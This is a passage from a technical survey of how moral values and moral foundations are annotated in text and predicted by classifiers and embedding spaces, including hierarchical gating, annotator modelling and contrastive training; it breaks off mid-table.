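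A change at the specific level can also change the label at the broad level. Trager and colleagues list tweets labelled differently in the older Twitter scheme and their own. One that reports a crowd chanting "No justice, no peace" changed from non-moral to proportionality. Another, which criticises a slogan as dismissive of oppression, changed from harm and cheating to inequality. The examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how often such changes occur.

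In other schemes, such as Yeste and Rosso's, a formula derives the upper-level labels from the specific ones. A classifier that reproduces these derived labels correctly has learned the formula, whether or not annotators think of the values in those groups. Kiesel and colleagues proposed a deeper taxonomy than Yeste and Rosso's in 2022, with 54 values grouped into 20 categories and broader groups above them.

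In the Moralization Corpus, annotators label the parts of an argument. They mark moral values on phrases, demands on clauses or whole sentences, and the people involved. In "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals", the suffering is the moral value and the call to stop eating meat is the demand. Where a demand is only implied, annotators write it out. These annotations separate a text that merely mentions child poverty from one that uses it to attack a mayor's spending. The two could easily be confused if each text had only a single label.

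### Do people agree more on broad labels?

It seems natural that people would agree more readily that a text is moral than on which value it expresses. Testing this is harder than it sounds, because the usual measures of agreement depend on how common a label is. Cohen's kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

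If two people each mark 4 of 100 comments as purity and 2 of their choices coincide, they agree on those 2 comments and on the 94 that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.96. But people who mark so few comments would agree on about 92 per cent by chance, so kappa is only 0.48. PABAK, an alternative that adjusts for rare labels, is $2p_o-1$ for a yes-or-no label and gives 0.92 for the same answers. Trager and colleagues report both kinds of measure, and describe most of their kappas as low and their adjusted scores as medium to high. Both figures are correct, but comparing a common broad label with a rare specific one can mislead on either scale.

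The published figures give mixed support to the natural view:

- Becker and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for whether a passage is a moralization. They did not have two people label all the finer parts independently, so there is no matching figure for the lower level.
- In the Portuguese part of *MFTCXplain* (2025), kappa exceeds 0.80 for "non-moral", but also for loyalty, subversion and degradation.
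- For the Moral Integrity Corpus, people reach an F1 of 82.9 out of 100 on whether a reply agrees with a rule, but only 30.8 (sanctity) to 57.3 (care) on the rule's foundations. Agreement with a rule is closer to a verdict than to a broad category, however, so this is indirect evidence.
- Ren and colleagues find low to moderate agreement on the Twitter corpus, with authority, loyalty and purity below care and fairness. This compares specific labels with each other and does not test "binding" as a label of its own.

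Broader labels can resolve only some disagreements between annotators. If one annotator labels a text as loyalty and another as authority, they still agree that it has moral content and that it falls under the broader "binding" category. But if a third reads it as a neutral report, they disagree with the other two even at the top level of the hierarchy, where the only question is whether the text has moral content.

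Annotators can often disagree about whether a passage moralizes. When Becker and colleagues gave 150 passages to five annotators, the two student assistants found moralizations in 23 to 24 per cent and the three experts in 38 per cent on average. Experts also rechecked the test passages first labelled non-moralizing and reclassified 278 as moralizations. This is a large correction for a test set of 1,584 passages, even though the label had a respectable kappa. The experts did not recheck the training passages in this way, so a classifier trained on them would learn a narrower idea of moralization than the one used to score it.

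ETHICS excludes most cases on which people disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped short scenarios on which workers disagreed, and kept longer Reddit cases only if at least 100 people had voted and 95 per cent of them gave the same verdict. They also collected about 1,000 contentious cases separately. The best model would be more uncertain about a contentious case than a clear one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. High accuracy on the main dataset is therefore little evidence of how a model handles cases like Dana's.

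### What a majority vote discards

Most researchers combine several people's answers into one label before training. Trager and colleagues count a label as present if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it. This rule treats a label chosen by half the annotators the same as a unanimous one, and drops any label chosen by fewer than half.

Taking a majority vote on each foundation can also remove a broad label that everyone agreed on. Suppose three people read an angrier version of Dana's sentence and choose loyalty, authority and fairness respectively. All three think it is moral, but no foundation gets more than one vote. If the broad label depends on which foundations win a majority, the text is labelled non-moral. If the vote on whether it is moral comes first, the text is unanimously labelled moral, but still has no majority foundation. Under the rule in *Measuring Moral Dimensions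 in Social Media with Mformer*, where one annotator is enough, it would get all three foundations.

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the Moral Integrity Corpus and keeps more of the spread in annotators' judgements. For each moral foundation, an annotator contributes +1 if the reply agrees with a rule based on that foundation, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The paper adds the three annotators' scores and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. This preserves the strength of a shared judgement, but a +1 and a −1 cancel out, so a disputed foundation can get the same middling score as an irrelevant one.

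Three annotators are also too few to tell an even split in the population from a small minority view. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses a subset of Social Chemistry 101 that is better suited to this, in which 50 people labelled each of 400 rules.

### Modelling each annotator

Ren and colleagues tried to predict each person's answer instead of a combined one. They used the Twitter corpus and trained a separate classifier for each foundation, with three possible answers: virtue, vice or absent. The classifiers start from BERT, a transformer released in 2018 that turns a tweet into 768 numbers. The simplest version ignores who the annotator is. A second version adds three adjustable numbers for each person:

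$$s_{ij}=Wh_i+b+B_j$$

Here $h_i$ represents tweet $i$, $W$ and $b$ are shared by all annotators, and $B_j$ holds annotator $j$'s leanings towards the three answers. If the shared scores for loyalty, betrayal and absent are 1.0, 0 and 1.2, the prediction is "absent". For an annotator with leanings of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, the scores become 1.5, 0 and 0.7, and the prediction changes to "loyalty". A third version compresses the tweet to 256 numbers and then gives each annotator a full set of weights, so annotators can respond to different features of a tweet.

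The researchers kept all the annotations of any one tweet together, so the test tweets were always new. These are the average macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for predicting individual answers:

| Version | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator information | 67.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| Three numbers each | 70.2 | 71.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 62.7 | 66.8 |
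| Own weights | 75.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 72.8 |

The improvement is too large and consistent for the disagreements to be noise. Ren and colleagues also argue that the binding foundations gain more because they are more ambiguous. This explanation fits authority and purity well, but loyalty gains only 7.9 points, hardly more than care's 7.7. The binding labels are rarer in this corpus, so their classifiers may have had more room to improve.

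It is less clear that the models have learned moral perspectives. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned leanings with a count of how often each person used each label, the second version did about as well. Much of its gain could therefore come from information about how readily each person applies labels. A cautious annotator may care about loyalty as much as anyone else but want clearer evidence that a tweet expresses it. Some groups of annotators also had no tweets in common, so differences between them may partly reflect the topics they were given.

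The third version did much worse when the researchers averaged its predictions for all 23 people and compared the result with combined labels. They take this as a warning that a good score on combined labels can hide variation between people. But the averaging also required the model to guess how people would label tweets on topics they had never seen, which probably explains some of the drop.

Information about the annotators' own values would help to separate moral outlook from labelling habits, but Ren and colleagues did not have it. Trager and colleagues collected their annotators' politics, religion and answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, and provide these on request. Their Reddit corpus could therefore support a more direct test, though a limited one, because five people did most of the labelling and the annotators leaned liberal as a group.

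## Classifiers that predict the broad category before the specific value

Annotators who follow a hierarchical scheme often settle the broad question first, and researchers can build classifiers that do the same. Such a classifier would decide whether Dana's sentence expresses any value, then whether it falls under a category such as conservation, and then whether it expresses conformity–rules. Answering the broad questions first might prevent many mistakes because they have more training examples. Yeste and Rosso tested this idea in their study of Schwartz's higher-order categories and found no reliable improvement, probably because a wrong "no" at an early step rules out every correct answer below it.

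### Three routes to nineteen values

All three designs in the study use DeBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. They differ in how they predict a set of values from the list of numbers it produces for each sentence.

Direct prediction takes one step. A final layer converts the list into 19 probabilities, one per value, and the classifier predicts every value whose probability reaches a threshold. It decides on each value separately, so a sentence can receive no values, one or several.

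The category-then-value design adds a classifier for the eight broader categories and uses it for hard gating. If this classifier rejects a category, the system marks all the values in that category as absent, even if their individual predicted probabilities were high.

The longest design, a cascade, adds another gate at the start that predicts only whether the sentence expresses any value. If the gate predicts "no", the cascade marks every category and value as absent.

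Suppose the value classifier gives conformity–rules a probability of 0.45 for Dana's sentence, with a threshold of 0.30, while the category classifier gives conservation 0.40, with a threshold of 0.50. Direct prediction assigns the value, but the gated system rejects it because conservation falls below its threshold. The two probabilities cannot both be right, because conformity–rules is part of conservation and so cannot be more likely than conservation. Separately trained classifiers can still produce this inconsistency, and when they do, hard gating always follows the category classifier.

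### The hierarchy in notation

Yeste and Rosso store the hierarchy in an incidence matrix $M$, with a row for each category and a column for each value. The entry $M_{cv}$ is 1 if value $v$ belongs to category $c$, and 0 otherwise. Here is a small part of it:

| | Conformity–rules | Benevolence–dependability | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-transcendence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
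| Social focus | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Personal focus | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If $y_v$ is 1 when a sentence expresses value $v$, the category labels follow from

$$y_c=1\ \text{ if }\ \sum_v M_{cv}\,y_v\ge 1,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Dana's sentence has a 1 for the first two values and a 0 for achievement. The row sums are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so the sentence belongs to every category in the table except personal focus.

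A hat marks a prediction. With $\hat p_c$ for the predicted probability of the category and $\tau_c$ for its threshold, the hard mask is

$$\hat y_v^{\text{gated}}=\hat y_v\times[\hat p_c\ge\tau_c],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. The predictions are hierarchy-consistent if, whenever $M_{cv}=1$ and $\hat y_v=1$, also $\hat y_c=1$.

Yeste and Rosso explain this condition as ruling out a value whose parent categories are all absent, but the formula is stricter and requires every parent to be present. The two would be equivalent in a true tree, where each value has one parent, but these values have several. In the experiments, the mask checks only one category at a time, so a system's predictions could be consistent with conservation and still contradict social focus.

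The matrix can also make a direct classifier's predictions consistent without a gate, by filling in the categories above the predicted values. Yeste and Rosso do this when they score prompted language models. Gating is therefore justified only if it improves accuracy.

### Why a gate cannot raise recall

Consider only the sentences that really express value $v$. Let $D$ mean that the direct classifier detects the value and $G$ that the gate is open. A gated system succeeds only if both happen:

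$$\text{Recall}_{\text{gated}}=P(D\text{ and }G)=P(D)\times P(G\mid D)\le P(D)=\text{Recall}_{\text{direct}}$$

The inequality holds because $P(G\mid D)$, the chance that the gate is open for a case the direct classifier detects, is at most 1. By the same reasoning, gated recall cannot exceed the share of true cases for which the gate is open.

Suppose a direct classifier finds 60 of 100 true cases. If a category gate passes 80 per cent of those, 48 remain, and if a presence gate then passes 90 per cent of the 48, about 43 remain. Recall falls from 0.60 to 0.43, although each gate looks fairly accurate by itself.

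The loss depends on which cases the gate blocks. If, for example, the direct classifier finds 60 of 100 true cases and the gate passes 80 of the 100, the two together still find 60 when the direct classifier would have missed all 20 blocked cases, but only 40 when it would have found them all. Vague sentences are likely to be hard for both classifiers, so the loss should usually be closer to 0 than to 20.

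The bound also holds only if the value classifier keeps the same threshold. If the gate removes enough false alarms, researchers can lower the value threshold and may recover some of the lost cases. One of the best gated systems in the study uses a value threshold of only 0.15.

In return for lower recall, a gate can improve precision. Suppose the direct classifier also raises 60 false alarms:

| System | Correct | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
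|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gates that stop half the false alarms | 43 | 30 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Gates that stop 50 of the 60 | 43 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The gates have to stop at least 46 of the 60 false alarms for F1 to improve. This follows from the definition of F1, which is twice the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of the number of predictions and the number of true cases. Deleting $k$ predictions, of which a share $q$ are correct, subtracts $2qk$ from the numerator and $k$ from the denominator, so F1 rises only if $q$ is less than half the current F1.

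This makes gating especially hard to justify when scores are low. For a value with an F1 of 0.3, a gate helps only if more than 85 per cent of the predictions it removes are wrong.

### A difficult benchmark

Scores near 0.3 are normal on the corpus that Yeste and Rosso used. The corpus comes from the ValueEval'24 competition and contains 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. The organisers, Touché (2024), machine-translated the texts into English and found the task much harder than the previous year's. The winner in 2023 reached an F1 of 0.56 on whole arguments and 20 value categories. In 2024 the two highest runs scored 0.39 and 0.35 on the original languages, and the best runs on the English translation scored 0.28. The second-placed team allowed at most one value per sentence. This restriction matters little because only about 6 per cent of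 sentences have more than one.

The winning team, Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues, divided its classifier by language and left the values as a flat list (*Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, 2024). A shared transformer fed nine separate output networks, one for each language, partly because the nine annotation teams labelled texts differently. The French texts have 1,111 value labels and the Hebrew texts 4,992, although the numbers of texts are similar. The team also gave the system the two preceding sentences and the values assigned to them.

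### Can a classifier learn the categories?

The eight categories form four opposing pairs, and Yeste and Rosso report the average F1 for each pair. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how common the categories are. Self-protection, for example, appears in 34.8 per cent of the test sentences, so a program that applied it to every sentence would get an F1 of 0.52. The second column below gives the average F1 that this approach would get for each pair, calculated from the published frequencies.

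| Pair | Answering "yes" every time | Text-only model, tuned thresholds | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth / self-protection | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Social / personal focus | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Self-transcendence / self-enhancement | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Openness to change / conservation | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The best scores range from 0.42 to 0.58, so the categories are learnable to some degree. But the apparently easiest pair, growth and self-protection, beats always answering "yes" by only 0.12, the smallest margin in the table. Self-transcendence and self-enhancement beat it by 0.25. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that the ranking follows how common the categories are.

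They wrongly credit threshold tuning with raising the score for social versus personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57. In their results, tuning the text-only model raises it only to 0.43. The models that reach 0.57 also receive extra inputs, such as named entities or scores for words associated with anxiety. The other 0.14 could come from these inputs or from combining them with tuning. Untuned scores for the models with extra inputs would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include them. For openness and conservation, tuning the text-only model lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.38.

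Yeste and Rosso's *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) provides better support for threshold tuning. A single tuned threshold raised a DeBERTa model's macro-F1 over the 19 values from 0.282 to 0.317 on average, and the score rose in all three training runs.

### What the gates did to the scores

Yeste and Rosso's main results test the links of the cascade separately: presence before category, and category before value.

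With the presence gate, the F1 score for growth and self-protection rises from 0.58 to 0.77 on the validation sentences, which the researchers used to choose settings. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the 0.77 covers only the sentences that pass the gate. About half of all sentences express no value, and removing most of them makes every category more common among the rest, which raises F1. If the gate were perfect, answering "yes" to both categories for every remaining sentence would already score about 0.74.

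On the full test set, where a value in a blocked sentence counts as missed, the gated and direct systems both score 0.58. The gated system scores 0.01 lower on two of the other pairs and 0.01 higher on openness and conservation. Lowering the gate's threshold from 0.50 to 0.10, so that it blocks fewer sentences, did not help.

For the link from category to value, the researchers took each category in turn and measured macro-F1 over the values inside it:

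| Category | Values | Best gated | Best direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 11 | 0.271 | 0.286 |
| Self-protection | 10 | 0.306 | 0.321 |
| Social focus | 10 | 0.326 | 0.330 |
| Personal focus | 9 | 0.287 | 0.305 |
| Openness to change | 4 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Conservation | 7 | 0.297 | 0.301 |
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 0.307 | 0.302 |
| Self-enhancement | 5 | 0.320 | 0.338 |

Direct prediction does better in seven of the eight categories, even though the gated scores are the best from a range of gate thresholds. The advantage is statistically significant in four: growth, self-protection, personal focus and self-enhancement. Averaging the probabilities of several direct classifiers is much simpler than gating and helped more, raising the score in seven categories, for example from 0.286 to 0.303 for growth.

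All these gaps are below 0.02, and Yeste and Rosso trained each model only once. Their significance tests resample the test sentences, so they do not show whether a difference would remain after retraining. In Yeste and Rosso's *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), the macro-F1 of a similar classifier had a standard deviation of about 0.004 over five training runs, though the variation may be larger for a category with only four or five values. The gaps of 0.015 or more are therefore probably real, while those of 0.005 or less could easily be chance. There is no sign of the improvement that gating was supposed to bring.

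### Presence as a task of its own

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* exists in two versions with different subjects. The February 2026 version is about moral presence, meaning whether a sentence expresses any of the 19 values. The best classifiers reached an F1 of about 0.74. This is a modest result for a component that can block every later prediction, since 50.8 per cent of test sentences express a value and answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. The system with a presence gate scored 0.313 on the 19 values, compared with 0.311 to 0.320 for direct classifiers and 0.332 for an ensemble of classifiers. These scores also come from single runs.

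Presence is the broadest label in the hierarchy, and the annotation teams applied it at very different rates. They found a value in 30 per cent of the French and English sentences and in 86 per cent of the Hebrew ones. The label therefore depends heavily on how readily annotators apply it, and a gate that reads only the English translation has to infer which team's standard applies. Predicting presence first passes that uncertainty on to every value below.

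In the December 2026 version, Yeste and Rosso ask whether a classifier's counts are accurate enough to compare bodies of text. They compare manifestos with news, and the nine source languages with each other, but not individual parties or newspapers.

A threshold of 0.5 produced 39 per cent too few value mentions, and the threshold that maximised macro-F1 produced 28 per cent too many. Thresholds chosen to match how often annotators had used each label brought the total within 1 per cent of the annotators' count, with the same macro-F1. Tuning for F1 tends to produce too many labels because, when F1 is low, keeping a prediction can raise it even if the prediction is probably wrong.

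A classifier can estimate totals accurately and still misestimate differences between groups. If its error rates are the same in two groups of texts, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (recall minus false-alarm rate). With a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 5.5. If gates reduced these rates to 0.43 and 0.01, it would appear as 4.2. A gate could therefore make real differences between groups harder to see even while it improved precision. But error rates often differ between groups. In this corpus, manifestos receive more false labels for the values they do express more often than news, which happens to offset the shrinkage in the measured difference.

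Gating helped more with a model that applied labels too often. Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model given a few labelled examples in its prompt, overcounted value mentions by 86 per cent without a presence gate and by 61 per cent with one. Even with the gate, its counts were much less accurate than those of the DeBERTa classifiers. The gated model's labels also made stimulation more common in news than in manifestos, the reverse of what annotators had found.

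### Keeping the doubt

Hard gates fail because of how they use the hierarchy, not because of the hierarchy itself. A gate turns a probability of 0.49 into a "no" and discards the information that the decision was close. Softer methods let the broad category influence the prediction of the specific value without ruling any value out.

Probabilistic conditioning multiplies probabilities where a hard gate multiplies by zero or one:

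$$P(v)=P(c)\times P(v\mid c)$$

The equation is exact because a sentence that expresses a value also belongs to the categories above it. If conservation has a probability of 0.4, and conformity–rules has a probability of 0.8 given conservation, then conformity–rules has a probability of 0.32. It passes a threshold of 0.30, whereas a hard gate at 0.5 on conservation would have removed it. If a value has several parent categories, each gives its own estimate of the value's probability, and these estimates have to be reconciled. Yeste and Rosso recommend this approach in their study of higher-order categories but did not test it there.

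Another option is a shared training objective. A single network predicts both levels, and training reduces the sum of their errors:

$$L=L_{\text{values}}+\lambda L_{\text{categories}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the categories matter. A rare value such as humility has few examples, but the network would also learn from the many sentences that share its categories. At prediction time, no category can rule out a value. Legkas and colleagues' winning system also shares a network, but across languages. Its success is encouraging for shared training in general but is not evidence about value categories.

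### Training on the circle

Yeste and Rosso tested a soft use of Schwartz's theory in *Beyond Independent Labels*, with the circle of values in place of the categories. They number the values in order around it and define the distance between values $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_{ij}=\frac{2}{19}\min(|i-j|,\,19-|i-j|).$$

Neighbouring values are about 0.11 apart, and the most distant are about 0.95 apart. During training, a penalty discourages the network from giving probability to values far from the correct one. If the correct answer is conformity–rules, a probability of 0.1 on tradition, one step away, adds about 0.01 to the penalty before weighting. The same probability on stimulation, nine steps away, adds about 0.09.

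The researchers also tested the penalty with the values in random order, and with distances based on how often two values occur in the same sentence. These distances form a simple label graph, a network whose links between labels come from the data.

| Training penalty | Macro-F1, mean of five runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.293 |
| Schwartz's circle | 0.296 |
| Random circle | 0.295 |
| Label co-occurrence | 0.295 |

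The differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the true circle does no better than a random one. The label graph had little information to use because so few sentences express more than one value. A different method, which treated neighbouring values as partly correct during training, reduced macro-F1 to 0.165.

### Adjusting the answer afterwards

Yeste and Rosso had more success when they left the trained classifier unchanged and used the circle only to choose the final set of values. For each candidate set, their decoder adds up how far each value clears its threshold in log-odds, adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for each pair of near neighbours, and subtracts 0.2 for each opposing pair. It then chooses the set with the highest total.

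Suppose a sentence clearly expresses power–dominance, but its score for universalism–concern, which is on the far side of the circle, is only 0.15 above that value's threshold. The penalty of 0.2 is larger than this margin, so the decoder drops universalism–concern. If the margin were 0.5, the decoder would keep both values. Dana's two values are three or four steps apart, too far for the bonus and too near for the penalty, so the decoder would treat them as independent.

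The decoder changed about 2.5 per cent of the test sentences. Macro-F1 was 0.294, compared with 0.293 without the decoder, because the researchers considered only settings that kept it nearly constant. A measure of how badly the errors fit the circle fell from 0.563 to 0.548, but it barely fell with random or co-occurrence distances.

Yeste and Rosso conclude that the true order of the values matters. It does matter on their measure, but that measure is based on the true circle, so a decoder that favours the true circle has a built-in advantage over one that favours a random order. An improvement in F1 would have been more independent evidence that the theory helps to identify values.

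It is also uncertain how many errors the circle could correct. In the February study of presence, Yeste and Rosso describe most mistakes as confusions between neighbouring or closely related values, such as benevolence–caring and universalism–concern. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, however, only 19 per cent of false alarms before decoding were within two steps of a correct value, and 51 per cent counted as opposite to every correct value. Wrong values chosen at random would give about 22 per cent for each. Many of the false alarms probably occur in sentences with no correct value, where any prediction counts as "opposite to every correct value" by definition. If so, the most common error is predicting a value where annotators saw none, which no arrangement of the values can fix.

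### Describing the values to the classifier

A classifier can also receive the theory as text. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) wrote 58 short entries that define the values, give guidance on applying them, or explain how they relate and differ. For each input, a search program found the two most similar entries and added them to the text given to the classifier. The researchers also varied how much of the surrounding document the classifier received.

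DeBERTa scored a macro-F1 of 0.260 with the sentence alone. The full document raised this to 0.285, and the two entries raised it to 0.314, averaged over three training runs. Each gain is larger than any difference between the gated and direct systems. Missing information seems to have been a bigger obstacle than missing structure, at least for this classifier.

The benefit did not depend much on choosing the right entries. DeBERTa still reached 0.311 when the researchers trained it with two random entries per sentence. It had apparently learned from repeated exposure to descriptions of the whole set of values. By contrast, relevant entries helped Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model that received no training on the task, at every input length, while random ones made little or no difference. The three language models in the study scored at most 0.241, but they date from 2024 and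 2025 and had no labelled examples, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

The experiment was not designed to test hierarchy. Fourteen of the 58 entries describe contrasts or relations among values, and the rest define single values or explain how to apply the labels. Training the classifier with and without those fourteen would show whether it benefits from information about how the values are organised or only from information about what each one means.

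## Learned spaces organised by moral values and ethical theories

In Yeste and Rosso's experiments, DeBERTa improved more from written descriptions of the values than from a hierarchy imposed on its answers. Researchers can also use moral theory earlier, to shape the embedding space itself. If training places texts with related values close together, the space will contain nested clusters of the kind Churchland imagined, and a simple classifier can predict the labels from them. The first moral spaces researchers found in language models were much simpler, with a single dimension from right to wrong.

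### A line from right to wrong

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, looked for moral judgements in the embeddings of whole sentences. Their score, which builds on earlier work by Jentzsch and colleagues, compares a question with two opposite answers:

$$\text{score}=\cos(\text{yes},\text{question})-\cos(\text{no},\text{question})$$

Suppose "Should I kill people?" has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with "Yes, I should" and 0.62 with "No, I should not". The score is the first value minus the second, −0.12, which means the question is closer to the "no" answer. The researchers averaged this score over ten phrasings, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?".

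They tested the score on 100 verbs that ranked as most positive or most negative on an older, word-based measure. That measure compares each verb with pleasant words such as "rainbow" and "vacation", and with unpleasant ones such as "cancer" and "poverty". The two measures correlated at 0.88 when the embeddings came from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences, and at 0.73 with an earlier encoder. Using only verbs from the two extremes inflates the correlations, and the comparison involved no human moral judgements. The positive verbs include "brunch" and "sightsee", and the negative ones include "miscount" and "suppurate", so the score may be measuring pleasantness rather than morality.

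Schramowski and colleagues also derived a moral direction without using any answers. They embedded questions about simple actions and applied principal component analysis, the method Guarini had used on hidden activations. With Sentence-BERT, the first component accounted for much more of the variation than any other, and it ran from actions such as "murder" to actions such as "welcome". This is unsurprising, because most of the chosen actions were either warm or harmful.

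Longer phrases were a harder test. "Kill people" was rated unacceptable and "kill time" acceptable, so the direction reflects more than the verb. But "kill time" also scored better than "help old people", and both scored better than "be moral". Travelling to the United States was rated acceptable and travelling to Germany was not. The researchers thought this difference might come from historical material in Wikipedia.

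### What a single score leaves out

Even an accurate score of this kind would not show why people disagree. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, give the example of immigration, where one person appeals to equal opportunities (fairness) and another worries about preserving a shared identity (loyalty). Their judgements depend on how much weight they give each value.

The same happens with Dana. Suppose reporting her friend scores +0.8 for fairness and −0.8 for loyalty. A reader who weights fairness at 0.7 and loyalty at 0.3 would score it +0.32 overall, and a reader with the opposite weights would score it −0.32. Their average is zero, which is also a sensible score for ordering more paper for the till. A single scale therefore cannot distinguish a moral conflict from a matter with no moral content, although most label taxonomies make that distinction first.

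Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, tried to predict the kind of moral concern instead. They took short vignettes from three psychology studies. One set describes 500 behaviours, each a good or bad example of a trait such as honesty. The other two contain 132 written scenarios and 69 descriptions of video clips, and each item violates one of five moral foundations. The researchers turned every vignette into numbers in several ways and trained standard classifiers on the results. These are the accuracies for logistic regression, a classifier that draws flat boundaries:

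| Vignettes | Sentence embedding | Main verb only | Emotion ratings of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 51.8% | 34.3% | 8.0% |
| Written scenarios | 65.8% | 58.6% | 23.3% |
| Video descriptions | 49.2% | 47.6% | 38.0% |

Xie and colleagues give chance accuracy as 10 per cent for every set. That is right for the behaviours, which have ten categories, but the other two sets have only five. Several unrelated methods scored the same 37.95 per cent on the video descriptions, which suggests that they always chose the most common category. The sentence embedding scores about 11 percentage points above that baseline, and it classifies roughly one more vignette correctly than the main verb alone. The results for the written scenarios are much stronger, because the most common category seems to cover only about a third of those cases.

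Single words caused some of the errors. The classifier assigned "A guy cheats his family out of their money and property" to fairness, probably because of "cheats", while the psychologists had labelled it loyalty. Many readers would accept both labels. The sentence embeddings of the 500 behaviours formed two visible groups, one of acceptable behaviours and one of unacceptable ones, with much less order within each. General-purpose embeddings seemed to capture the distinction between right and wrong more clearly than the distinctions between specific moral concerns.

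### Training by comparison

Contrastive training changes the space directly. It takes a reference sentence, a second sentence that should lie near it and a third that should lie further away, and adjusts the network until the distances come out right. With one such triple, the penalty is

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_-/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the cosine between the reference and the sentence that should be near, and $s_-$ is the cosine between the reference and the sentence that should be far. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the penalty responds to the difference between the two cosines.

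Take these three sentences:

- Reference: "Dana betrayed her closest friend by telling the manager."
- Near: "The striker sold his team's tactics to a rival club."
- Far: "Dana stood by her closest friend and told the manager nothing."

An untrained space would probably get them wrong, because the first and third share most of their words. If $s_+$ is 0.3, $s_-$ is 0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.1, the penalty is about 5.0. If training moves the cosines to 0.7 and 0.3, it falls to about 0.02. For this to happen, the network has to give less weight to the shared subject and more to the betrayal. In practice, the network processes many triples at once, and the sum in the denominator also includes the sentences from the other triples.

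Park and colleagues applied this method to the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, whose labels split each foundation into a virtue and a vice. The near tweet had the same labels as the reference. For half of the data, the far tweet had the opposite labels, such as care and loyalty for a reference labelled harm and betrayal. For the other half, its labels came from other foundations, such as cheating and purity (the corpus's name for sanctity) for the same reference.

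They compared the result with the space of the original sentence encoder, without further training, and with one produced by unsupervised contrastive training, which needs no labels. In that training, the network encodes the same tweet twice while randomly switching off some of its units, and learns to place the two slightly different encodings close together. This trains it to recognise a tweet despite small disturbances, but not to group different tweets about betrayal.

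### Were labels necessary?

Labels were needed to separate the moral foundations. The researchers froze each space and trained a single layer on top to predict the labels. Macro-F1 was 56.7 out of 100 with the label-trained space, 39.4 with the original encoder and 36.2 after unsupervised training. The unsupervised method used over 29,000 tweets and the labelled one only 5,304 triples, so more text did not make up for the missing labels.

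A second test used words from a moral dictionary compiled by other researchers. In the label-trained space, a clustering procedure split the words most cleanly into nine groups, close to the ten virtues and vices. In the original encoder's space, the cleanest split was into two groups. Park and colleagues connect this with Schramowski's distinction between dos and don'ts, which is plausible, though even that split was weak. When the procedure had to make ten groups, 71 per cent of words in the label-trained space fell in a group where their own label was the most common. In the original encoder's space, 56 per cent did, so the encoder contained some information about specific foundations before any moral training. The experiment shows that labels were needed to turn this information into clear clusters, at least for a BERT-sized encoder.

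The broader levels of the hierarchy are less satisfactory. These are the average cosines between test tweets with different virtue labels:

| | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Fairness | | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Loyalty | | | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Authority | | | | 0.42 |

Care and fairness are the least similar pair, though they would be close if the space followed the division into individualizing and binding foundations. The three binding pairs have an average similarity of 0.39, almost the same as the 0.38 for pairs that cross the division. Among the vices, betrayal, subversion and degradation form a loose group, but harm and cheating are again the least similar pair.

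Care and purity are the virtues closest to each other, the same pairing that Reblitz-Richardson found most often in a language model. The most likely cause here is the choice of tweets. Park and colleagues noticed that the word "god" often appears under both labels, especially in messages about relief after Hurricane Sandy. In the original encoder's space, care was no closer to purity than to loyalty, so the pairing probably comes from training on this corpus.

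The space also separates moral from non-moral tweets poorly. Non-moral tweets are scattered throughout it, about as similar to each moral label as to one another. Half of the added layer's errors were moral tweets classified as non-moral, compared with 28.5 per cent for a BERT classifier trained in the ordinary way, which also had a higher macro-F1, at 62.2. Training probably caused this weakness. A contrastive space learns the distinctions in its triples, and these triples left out most of the non-moral tweets and mostly compared moral tweets with one another.

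### Four theories in one space

To build several levels into a space, the training has to say which texts are distant relatives as well as which are close ones. Kim and colleagues do this in HiVES, the embedding space at the centre of *VALUEFLOW*. They use four hierarchies of different depths:

| Source | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz values | 3 | Self-transcendence → benevolence → caring |
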